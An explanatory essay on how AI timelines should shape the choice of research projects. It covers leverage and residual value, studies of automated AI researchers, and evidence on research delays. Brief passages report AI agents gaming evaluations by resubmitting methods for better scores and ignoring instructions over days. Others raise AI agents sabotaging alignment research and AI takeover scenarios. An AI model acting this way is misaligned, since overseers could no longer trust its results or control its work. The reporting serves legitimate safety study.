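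He also worries that current work in agent foundations may be on the wrong track. If so, passing it on could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it, which would make r negative.

One recent experiment suggests that this can happen. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five AI agents on nine families of machine-learning research tasks, with and without a record of earlier related work. The record made the agents more efficient on average. But in some cases they anchored on the earlier work or searched too little afterwards, and the benefit disappeared. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons. The study recommends that agents test inherited assumptions explicitly and keep exploring alternatives. Human theorists could make this easier by recording their failed attempts and doubts alongside the approach they favour.

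A commenter called Kajus noted that Nesov's idea depends on an AI that is really trying to help. Another, Haiku, thought the AI would not be trying to help, and called the argument a way for people to feel better about what they were already doing. If the AIs doing the research sabotage it, giving them an unfinished theory is useless or even harmful.

The problem remains even if the AI has no harmful goals. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what an experiment implies about the safety of a future system. Experts can check success on crisp tasks, but they may reasonably disagree about fuzzy ones, and people are often systematically wrong about them. If developers train AI to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers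 miss. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anybody notices them.

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. This supports half of Nesov's argument, because the less people can trust an AI's choice of direction, the more they need directions they understand themselves. But they also have to judge the theory the AI produces, and a partial understanding may not be enough for that. So the most useful work for a theorist before handing over to AI might be finding out how to tell a good answer from a bad one. Another commenter concluded much the same, that if AI help is close, people need a way to verify an approach and some idea of whether it can work.

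### How well do AI systems carry research forward?

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues came fairly close to the handover Nesov has in mind. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a certain kind of model expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with credits, rented processors and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

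They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the runs, twelve of the project's collaborators had given a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. The agents completed all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, and began with hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas.

The agents responded poorly when those ideas didn't work. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests with synthetic or hand-picked data, and neither changed its basic approach after that. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, often for reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Both finished with more than half of their credits unspent. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,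 it saw most of the same failures.

Two papers make a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also says it was already sceptical of runaway AI self-improvement. It plans to repeat the test with stronger models.

For someone who expects to leave a theory unfinished, how the agents failed is more informative than their scores. They found the obvious first ideas without help, so notes containing only those ideas would add little. They were bad at judging when a negative result was convincing, what a good answer would look like, and where to turn next. Years of human work on a problem can supply some of that judgment. The experiment didn't test whether it would help, because the agents received only the question and some context, with no hints. The agents also increasingly ignored written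 instructions as the days went by, which is a reason for caution.

Automated researchers do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in language models that have public tests, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on small models. Their best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

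For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

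In their experiments, thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. This seems to count against Nesov, but all sixty started with a survey of published research, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas. When the team removed the survey from a run on one fault, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind. The agents also relied heavily on what they had read, and 98% of their methods for the same fault used one technique that builds on an earlier paper. So existing research seems to steer AI researchers, but it can also narrow their search, which is part of what Charbel-Raphaël feared.

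In two other experiments, human direction did help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents made faster progress when each started with a different direction. Without directions, they soon settled on the same few approaches. The best agent recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, compared with 23% for the best method two of the researchers tuned by hand in a week. But when the team tried one of the agents' top ideas on a commercial-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

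In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied how much direction humans gave an AI agent that wrote tests for other AI research agents. A harder test was better, as long as it was also valid. For a test of judging whether a paper's authors had answered a reviewer's criticism, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on the version written with one sentence of human guidance, and 65.9 on the version written with a detailed specification and a selection of sources from a human. On another test, about avoiding research ideas already known to fail, the drop was smaller, from 90.7 to 84.4. Each test had only ten tasks, but this is the nearest thing to direct evidence for Nesov's claim that people steer AI research better once they have worked out a direction in detail.

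All three experiments had something to measure, which an unfinished theory often lacks. The essay *Agent foundations* compares research in that field to Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation. Turing was trying to understand computation well enough to build better computers, but he probably didn't overcome his difficulties by running experiments. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluated AI agents on long research tasks, found them more like engineering optimisers than fully autonomous researchers.

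A theorist who answered the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* had a similar experience. The theorist's collaborator tries to hand work to language models about once a day. The models are good at finding known facts and writing code, and they can occasionally complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. They had almost always been useless for anything new, though the pair were still testing the latest models, including Fable, when the theorist wrote the answer.

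That is one team's report, and AI has since produced new mathematics, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. But that conjecture was already a precise question. In agent foundations, much of the work is finding the precise question, and AI seems least able to take over that part at present. A theorist's unfinished work is probably worth most while AI can carry out research but still has poor judgement about what to pursue. If its judgement improves, it will need less of her guidance, and r will fall again.

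### Slow data and other causes

AI may be able to think much faster than people, but some research is limited by the speed of the processes it studies. In the discussion of Nesov's post, a commenter called avturchin argued that human research on ageing is still useful, though many people see no point in it because they say AI will solve ageing. Most of that research, avturchin said, consists of collecting data on very slow processes, and the more data there are, the more easily AI can take over the work.

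Suppose a study has to follow the same volunteers for ten years, and transformative AI arrives in year six. If the study started today, six years of measurements would be available by then, and the rest would take only four more years. If researchers left the problem to AI, the study would still take ten years after AI arrived, because computing power can't make volunteers age faster. The six years saved are the residual value of starting now. They would be worth less if AI found a substitute, such as a blood test that predicts years of ageing from a few months of change. A researcher planning such a study might store samples and record more than she needs, because she can't know what AI will be used to look for.

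Residual value also helps with a broader claim, that short timelines make work on global poverty, animal welfare or nuclear risk useless. People who believe this usually think that AI will solve these problems, that it will kill everyone, or that it will change the world too much for today's plans to matter. Each of these amounts to setting r near zero. (For some of this work r hardly comes into it, because the benefit is quick. A bed net against malaria lasts about three years.)

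AI may well solve problems that mainly need an invention. It could discover a malaria drug, for example, and no industry benefits from malaria. But many problems persist after someone finds a solution. People still go without effective HIV drugs when governments withdraw funding. Cheap meat grown from cells would have to overcome food laws, reluctant customers and a farming industry that will also have AI. It could still spread quickly if AI designed the factories and rich investors built many at once. On balance, r looks higher for work on laws and attitudes than for work on inventions. It may exceed one for a campaign against a cruel farming method that AI is about to make cheap.

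The catastrophe argument lowers r only in proportion to the risk, as it does for research. The upheaval argument is harder to assess, but people have predicted such upheaval before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and treaties remained useful in a world with nuclear weapons. One failed prediction about another technology is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to set r at zero.

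A high r doesn't show that a cause deserves the money, either. Work on animal welfare could keep nearly all its value and still do less good than work on AI safety. That is a claim about V, and nothing about residual value refutes it. A more moderate view is that AI reduces the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90%. That would justify moving a lot of money without making those causes useless. A project that kept 30% of its value would still be the better choice if it started out at least 3.4 times as good as an alternative that lost nothing.

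## Should scenarios in which AI arrives early count for more?

The formulas so far give a project that pays off in time the same score whether AI arrives in year 3 or year 30. Many people in AI safety think early arrival should count for more. If transformative AI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared for it, so each piece of finished work may change the outcome more than it would if AI came later. A researcher who accepts this can consider a wide range of arrival dates possible, agree that AI will probably come late, and still choose projects as if it will come early.

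Her reason is leverage, which means how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given date. To put it into the formula, she weights each arrival date by its probability times its leverage, and credits a project only with the dates that fall after it pays off:

weighted value = V × Σ p(t) × L(t), over every year t after the payoff time

Here p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t, and L(t) is the leverage of work in that case. If L is 1 in every year, the sum is just S(payoff time), which gives the discounting rule again. (To change one thing at a time, residual value is back at zero.)

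At a 10% hazard, there is a 19% chance that AI arrives in the first two years, before either project is any use. However much those arrivals matter, they can't affect the choice. Arrivals between years 2 and 8 have a probability of 0.81 − 0.43 = 0.38, and only A is ready for them. Arrivals after year 8 have a probability of 0.43, and both projects are ready. If she gives the late arrivals a leverage of 1 and the middle ones a leverage of L, the scores are

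A: 1 × (0.38L + 0.43)

B: 3 × 0.43 = 1.29

A overtakes B when 0.38L is more than 0.86, which means an L of more than about 2.3.

Someone with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast needs an L of only about 1.4 to prefer A, while someone with Ord's needs about 5. The threshold also rises with B's value. If B were worth 10, L would have to be more than 10 even at the 10% hazard. A strict cut-off gives every date after it a leverage of zero. A shortage of early work can't justify that, but it can justify discounting late payoffs much more steeply, and for two projects as close as A and B this may lead to the same choice as the cut-off.

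### How scarce is early work?

The argument predates the current forecasts. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, which makes an extra researcher-year about ten times as valuable when the total is 10 as when it is 100.

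He then asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work before anyone needed the solution. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though almost everyone expected AI to come late. The answers varied a lot, however. Estimates of the last factor ran from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warned that changing from one person's figures to another's might reverse the conclusion.

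The researcher can use his model to estimate L. If leverage falls by a steady percentage for each year that AI takes to arrive, the effect is the same as adding to the hazard rate. At a 10% hazard, A overtakes B once leverage falls by more than 7.5% a year. Leverage is inversely proportional to total work in this model, so this happens when total work grows by more than about 8% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. At 10% growth, B is worth 0.90 times as much as A, and at 25% only 0.42 times as much. The growth figures are only a rough guide because they describe a whole movement and end in 2021, but they show that the argument works without an extreme assumption.

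The leverage bonus depends on the researcher's work having no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt's other model drops that assumption. If work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total today is still a 1% increase decades later, the benefit no longer depends on when AI arrives. That removes the leverage bonus, and on his colleagues' estimates the late problem became about one and a half times as valuable. Project B may be slow because other people have to build on it. If it brings those people into the field, it deserves a much smaller leverage penalty than a result that nobody reads for six years.

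The two models partly reflect an older disagreement. In an earlier essay, Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing directions, improving skills and growing the field, with more research on specific risks in the decades after. Cotton-Barratt replied that only people working now can address risks that arrive early, while many people will be able to work on those that arrive late.

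### Forethought's three scenarios

The note describes three scenarios, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This would probably happen somewhat before transformative AI in Ord's sense. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely does so first, progress afterwards is fast, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, the leader is probably still American, though China has a substantial chance, and the world has had a decade to get used to AI of roughly today's level. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which leaves more time to use human-level AI for safety work.

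People usually give three reasons why researchers have more leverage if AI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, and there will be a higher risk of AI takeover to reduce. The AI safety community also has close ties to the companies now in the lead, and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. Later arrival gives people time to build money, staff and understanding. It also gives governments and other funders time to notice the danger, so the world is more likely to deal with it without any particular researcher's help.

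Forethought adds a factor that the usual argument leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be a good one:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the last term for each date. They counted a future as valuable only if it was close to the best possible, and multiplied together the probabilities of overcoming four obstacles to reaching such a future.

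| Chance of | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good starting values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
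| Avoiding failures in reflecting on values or reconciling them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than in 2027 for Mia and 54% more for Will. The main drawback of 2027 is a higher risk that a small group seizes power, and the main drawback of 2045 is the greater influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore favour 2027 only if she could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. (Mia's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows her gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order.)

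These estimates slightly favour Project A. They are higher for 2035 than for 2027, but the choice between the projects depends on how arrivals between years 2 and 8 compare with later ones. Arrivals between years 2 and 8 fall roughly between 2028 and 2034, when the estimates are rising towards their peak, while many of the later arrivals fall well past it. If we draw straight lines between the three dates and keep the value constant after 2045, arrivals between years 2 and 8 are on average 5 to 25% more valuable than later ones. At a 10% hazard, A then overtakes B if early work reduces takeover risk about twice as much as late work does, instead of 2.3 times.

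The result changes if the researcher wants to improve the future in another way, such as by making AI-assisted coups harder. That work matters only if humanity also avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. Forethought is unsure whether the scope for such improvements will grow or shrink over time, so it tentatively favours scenarios more than ten years away. Early arrivals would then have an L below 1, and B's lead would grow.

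Mia calls several of her numbers illegible guesses, and Will says he is especially unsure of his figures for the last of the four obstacles. Both had expected later arrival to make the future look better, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds, partly after considering China's role. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make the 2027 future look the most valuable. Their agreement on the order of the dates isn't strong evidence either, since they work together and Will credits Mia with one of his arguments. They consider the extra term in the formula the more important contribution, and a comparison of leverage seems to need it.

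### The case for focusing on early arrival anyway

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the main objection in a comment on Ord's essay for Forethought. He agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still focus on short ones. His own forecast is fairly broad, with a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. If the hazard stays the same after that, B still leads A slightly, by about 0.92 to 0.79, but A overtakes it once early arrivals count only about 1.3 times as much as late ones.

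Besides neglect, he gives three reasons for early scenarios to count for more. It is easier to design work for a world that has changed less. Early scenarios are also riskier, and he thinks most work does more good where the risk is higher. Finally, he expects people to think more clearly about near and concrete problems, mostly for psychological reasons.

The claim about risk has a limit, because one more safety method may achieve very little in a scenario where a takeover is close to certain. Work makes the most difference where the outcome is still in doubt, so a researcher who expects early arrival to be nearly hopeless should assign it less leverage.

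Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less often true. The formula already assumes the first point, since it gives A full credit for late arrivals. If A instead depended on the details of present systems and kept only half its value for arrivals after year 8, early arrivals would have to count 2.8 times as much at a 10% hazard, up from 2.3. One way work could carry over, according to Forethought, is that a research community formed to deal with early arrival can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

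The counterargument he finds most appealing, which is close to Forethought's, is that perhaps a large share of all work should go towards making the future better, beyond avoiding a takeover, and that this work may have more leverage if AI arrives later. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay, objected that AI companies similarly argue that AI may come soon and that they should therefore be at the frontier to make it safe, but then push the frontier forward. The leverage formula leaves out this effect because it treats the probability of each arrival date as fixed. A researcher therefore has to count separately any harm from making early arrival more likely and any benefit from delaying AI.

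### Hedging and betting

Ord accepts part of the leverage argument. He recommends hedging against early arrival, by which he means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. Betting on early arrival means acting as if it will happen. In the formula, hedging raises L for early dates but keeps it above zero for late ones, while betting sets L to zero for every late date.

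He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more than they do. But he suspects that people already working on the AI transition hedge strongly, and that some may have started to bet, though he admits it is hard to see everything they are working on. A commenter disagreed that these people even hedge strongly, arguing that the field does too much alignment research and too little to slow AI down, and that reports on problems other than alignment almost never cover how to solve them if AI came soon.

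Ord also points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He says this effect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. On his forecast, that risk lowers the value of a five-year project by 20%, so neglect would matter as much if it made immediate work 25% more valuable.

This bonus for working while few people are in the field is easy to count twice. It depends on when somebody does the work, whereas leverage depends on when AI arrives. The researcher would spend her two years on either A or B now, so present neglect may help both. It is a clearer reason not to spend the next five years getting qualifications before starting useful work.

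In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, but he rejected the idea that everyone should stick to projects with a payoff in the next year or two. He said the chance of early arrival might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even by half, but the project would still be the better choice if it did 10 or 100 times as much good. After a 50% loss, a project ten times as good as its rival is still five times as good. A leverage of 2 or 3 for early dates would not usually outweigh a fivefold advantage, though it could easily reverse a choice between projects as close as A and B.

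### What can this researcher do?

A scenario has high leverage if suitable work would change its outcome a lot. It is tractable for a particular person if she can do such work before AI arrives, so a high-leverage scenario can still leave her with nothing useful to do. An experienced engineer at an AI company might finish a safety test in three months, while a first-year student might need three years to learn how to design one.

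The formula can hide this because it assumes she has a good Project A. Suppose her best two-year project would be worth only 0.3 because she lacks the skills or contacts to do it well, while her slower project is still worth 3. At a 10% hazard, she should prefer the quick project only if early arrivals count at least about 10 times as much as late ones. If she can't finish anything useful within eight years, giving earlier arrivals more weight won't help her choose between her projects.

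One LessWrong commenter found Ord's essay heartening because preparing for later arrival gives people who are very young or have few resources something worthwhile to do. Such people, the commenter wrote, can do little about early arrival short of something desperate. A student could give up a degree to try to stop superintelligence, for example, but could only do that once.

Forethought makes a similar distinction between researchers and funders. It finds it plausible that people who know the field well and can start direct work on takeover risk today should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects need time to grow and new staff need training, so nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. If progress is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. For someone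 choosing a project, Forethought's examples are perhaps more useful than its averages. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Outreach to school and college students, support for politicians early in their careers and building up AI safety research in China all need longer. So the engineer and the student could agree on every p(t) and L(t) and still be right to choose different projects, A for the engineer and B for the student.

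## Can a researcher predict when a project will pay off?

So far we have treated the date of AI's arrival as uncertain but assumed that Project B pays off after exactly eight years. Nobody knows a payoff time that precisely. The two years of work on B might overrun, and the six years of waiting are a guess about what other people will do.

The discounting rule can allow for this. If q(t) is the probability that a project pays off at time t, then

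expected value = V × Σ q(t) × S(t)

so the researcher averages the survival probability over all the possible payoff dates.

Suppose B has a one in six chance of paying off after three years, because somebody adopts it almost at once, and otherwise takes nine. Its expected payoff time is still eight years. At a 10% hazard, its value becomes

3 × [1/6 × 0.729 + 5/6 × 0.387] = 1.33

which is slightly more than the 1.29 it had before. At a 25% hazard, the value rises from 0.30 to 0.40, a gain of a third. The survival curve falls most steeply at the start, so at 25%, finishing five years early adds about 13 times as much as finishing one year late takes away. Finishing early is only five times less likely, so B comes out ahead.

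The gain depends on the shape of her forecast. If she were sure that AI would arrive between years 8 and 10, with every point in between equally likely, B would be worth 1.75 if its payoff time were uncertain and 3 if it reliably took eight years. An average payoff time also leaves out the chance that nobody ever uses the result. If she hasn't already allowed for that in B's value, a chance of about 3% cancels the gain at a 10% hazard, and a chance of about one in four cancels it at a 25% hazard.

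The cut-off rule has no obvious way to handle this. With a cut-off at 6.6 years, project B has a one in six chance of paying off in time, but the rule doesn't specify how high that chance must be.

### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to asking for a payoff date at all, in a comment on the post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team set its window of about ten years. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to work out in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory, and then to imagine them considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

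He also thinks this way of reasoning is itself harmful, because it creates a sense of scarcity and tension that steers people away from deep questions. That could be true even if researchers were good at predicting payoff times.

Newton and Darwin are examples selected for their success, though. To judge the value of open-ended curiosity, we would have to look at everyone who followed theirs, including those who found nothing. Newton himself spent years on alchemy. One person replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

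An unforeseeable breakthrough can also take a very long time to become useful. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of producing something worth 1,000, which gives it a value of 10 before discounting. At a 10% hazard, the project is worth 3.5 if the breakthrough comes into use after ten years, much more than A or B, but only 0.05 if it takes fifty. On Ord's forecast, which gives a 10% chance of a wait longer than a century, the fifty-year version is worth at least 1, slightly more than A. Ngo's argument is therefore much stronger for somebody whose timeline has a long tail than for somebody who expects a steady 10% risk.

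*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, uses the telescope as an example with a shorter delay. A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass in October 1608. Galileo heard about it the following June, built his own with Venetian glass, and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to look for, and found moons around Jupiter.

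A reader, Davi, objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added context about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Another reader, Dan, thought Galileo was curious because the telescope offered definite answers to questions that people could previously only speculate about. Galileo also relied on craftsmen who had learned to make good lenses in order to sell spectacles. His example is a good argument for exploring when a new instrument has just appeared, which is roughly how Bau sees AI today. It gives little support to research that has no way of checking its answers.

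Bau wants to know what thinking is, even if there is no practical reason to find out, so his case doesn't depend on usefulness. A researcher with that aim gets her payoff when she understands the answer. If she understands it before AI arrives, she doesn't need to worry about a six-year wait.

Unforeseen uses can be harmful too. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until recently, and so helped create the risks that safety researchers now study. Ngo replied that deep learning took over when the field stopped trying to understand cognition and started optimising measurable scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight.

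### Does feedback make research faster?

The Google DeepMind team would want the quick feedback its window provides even if AGI were 20 years away. It thinks long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers who can check each step make faster progress for the same effort.

Because researchers easily fool themselves, the team recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's systems that track progress towards the real goal. It allows about two weeks for an exploratory project, or longer in areas where experiments are slow. After that, the researcher should look for a proxy task that confirms what she thinks she has learned. If she can't find one, she may extend the project once and should then move on.

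The team's best evidence comes from its own mistake. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many simpler parts in the hope that people can interpret them. It measured progress largely by how accurately those parts could reproduce the original activity. Some scores improved, but in the first six months the team learned little about whether the tools would do what it hoped. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that detectors built with these tools would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

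This is one team's account of one method, so it can't establish that feedback speeds up research in general. But it is a clear example of researchers making measurable progress for months without learning whether or when their work would pay off.

The Google DeepMind team's favourite example of a quick payoff fits its advice less well. Anthropic's repair of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Another project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal before producing any findings. Google DeepMind attributes his success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. The audit result supports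 Ngo's claim that useful work is hard to plan, although its payoff time was very short.

Feedback can also make a slow project worth trying, because it lets the researcher stop. At a 25% hazard, the uncertain version of B was worth 0.40 and A was worth 0.56. Suppose that six months of work on B would reveal whether it will take three years or nine. If the answer is nine, she drops B and does A, which then pays off two and a half years from the start. Beginning with B is now worth

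1/6 × 1.27 + 5/6 × 0.49 = 0.62

and she should try B first. If the six-month test misses half of the quick successes, however, the figure falls to 0.55, and she should do A from the beginning.

Much of the dispute is about how often short trials lead to that mistake. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that strict time limits might prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much this matters. They want some of the field to explore this way, but they expect that too many people already do, because it is what many researchers enjoy most. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, warns instead that if researchers have to beat simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever passes that test, whether or not it helps anybody understand the model better.

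Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, agrees that a field needs feedback but denies that ambitious interpretability lacks it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he describes two kinds of measurement. Researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and see how much worse the network performs. They can also disable everything outside the small circuit they think produces a behaviour and see whether the behaviour persists.

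Researchers have made a lot of progress by such measures. In 2022 they needed more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it trained specially to be easier to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests.

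These measurements can show a researcher that she is getting closer to understanding a network. To estimate a payoff time, she also needs to know how much understanding is enough to be useful, and nobody seems to know that. Google DeepMind says it couldn't work out what a lower but still imperfect error on its own old scores would allow anyone to do. Gao proposes an intermediate goal, a fully interpretable version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-1, which he thinks would teach researchers a lot about how to interpret GPT-2. But he grants that a full understanding of neural networks might not be possible. One commenter who supports the work thought that calling a programme promising should mean it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. At a 10% annual hazard, a ten-year wait would remove 65% of the programme's value.

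### How long have other fields waited?

Medicine has a longer record to learn from. People often say that medical research takes 17 years on average to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found the figure much less reliable than it sounds. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take* points out that they timed different, though overlapping, parts of the process. One estimate added together results from separate studies of different stages. Morris and colleagues calculated that allowing for the uncertainty in a single stage would turn that estimate into a range of 17 to 23 years.

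The delays in their review depend heavily on where researchers started and stopped the clock:

| What researchers timed | Delay |
|---|---|
| Academic research to commercial product, US manufacturing including drugs | 7 years |
| Enabling science to a drug on the market | 28 years on average, range 11 to 67 |
| Publication to UK clinical guideline | median 8 years, range 0 to 49 |
| First description of a treatment to a highly cited paper on it | median 24 years, middle half 14 to 44 |
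| Start of clinical testing to US marketing approval | 7.5 years |

At a 10% hazard, a project with an 11-year delay keeps 31% of its value and one with a 67-year delay keeps about 0.1%. Both belong in the same row of the table, so an average would give a researcher very little idea of what her own project is worth. Evidence is also scarcest for the slowest work. Only one of the papers followed research all the way into practice, and Morris and colleagues struggled to find any figures for basic research.

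Delays can also shrink when people badly want the result. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how the wait for a vaccine could fall from 17 years to 17 months. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But those vaccines drew on decades-old research, so the crisis shortened only the last stage of the delay.

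*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) studies papers that attract few citations for years and then a great many. The citation models of the time couldn't predict which papers would do this. The most extreme cases became important outside the disciplines they were published in. This supports Ngo's view, since an author can hardly plan for users in a field she doesn't work in.

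Other findings about these papers are less encouraging for somebody with a neglected theory. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan recalls his earlier finding that an almost uncited paper's chance of being discovered falls rapidly with each further year of neglect. Late recognition also doesn't necessarily mean a paper was ahead of its time. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references largely at random, and some of the simulated papers become famous after a ten-year delay.

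Citations by other scientists are also a poor guide to practical use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) took 852,919 papers and measured how delayed their recognition was, once by citations in other papers and once by citations in patents. The correlation between the two was 0.09, so a paper that scientists took up late was hardly more likely than any other to be one that inventors took up late. (Patents are an imperfect record too, because inventors often use research that they don't cite.)

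### How well do researchers predict their own schedules?

The researcher in the example also has to estimate how long her own part of the work will take. Evidence from clinical trials suggests that she will probably be too optimistic. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues contacted the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 of them made forecasts about their own trial. On average, they gave a 72% chance of finishing on time. Of the 536 trials that the team could check, 13% finished on time.

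The investigators were also too hopeful about recruiting enough patients (79% forecast, 43% actual). They did better on whether the trial would show a statistically significant benefit (60% forecast, 43% actual), and had some ability to tell which trials would show one. They had almost no ability to tell which trials would finish on time, and answering 50% every time would have been more accurate. About 27% of similar trials finished on time, and that record would have been a far better guide than the investigators' judgement.

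Only one in six of the people contacted took part in the study. It also counted a trial that closed a day late as late, so it doesn't show how long the overruns were. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* lists some likely causes of optimism about patient numbers: planners rely too much on their past successes, overlook differences between studies, and rate themselves above average. Muench's Third Law, a piece of trial folklore, is to divide the promised number of patients by at least ten. Forecasts made late in clinical development, however, are fairly reliable in aggregate, according to *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*. But these forecasts are about whether a treatment works, which is also what Benjamin and colleagues' investigators predicted best.

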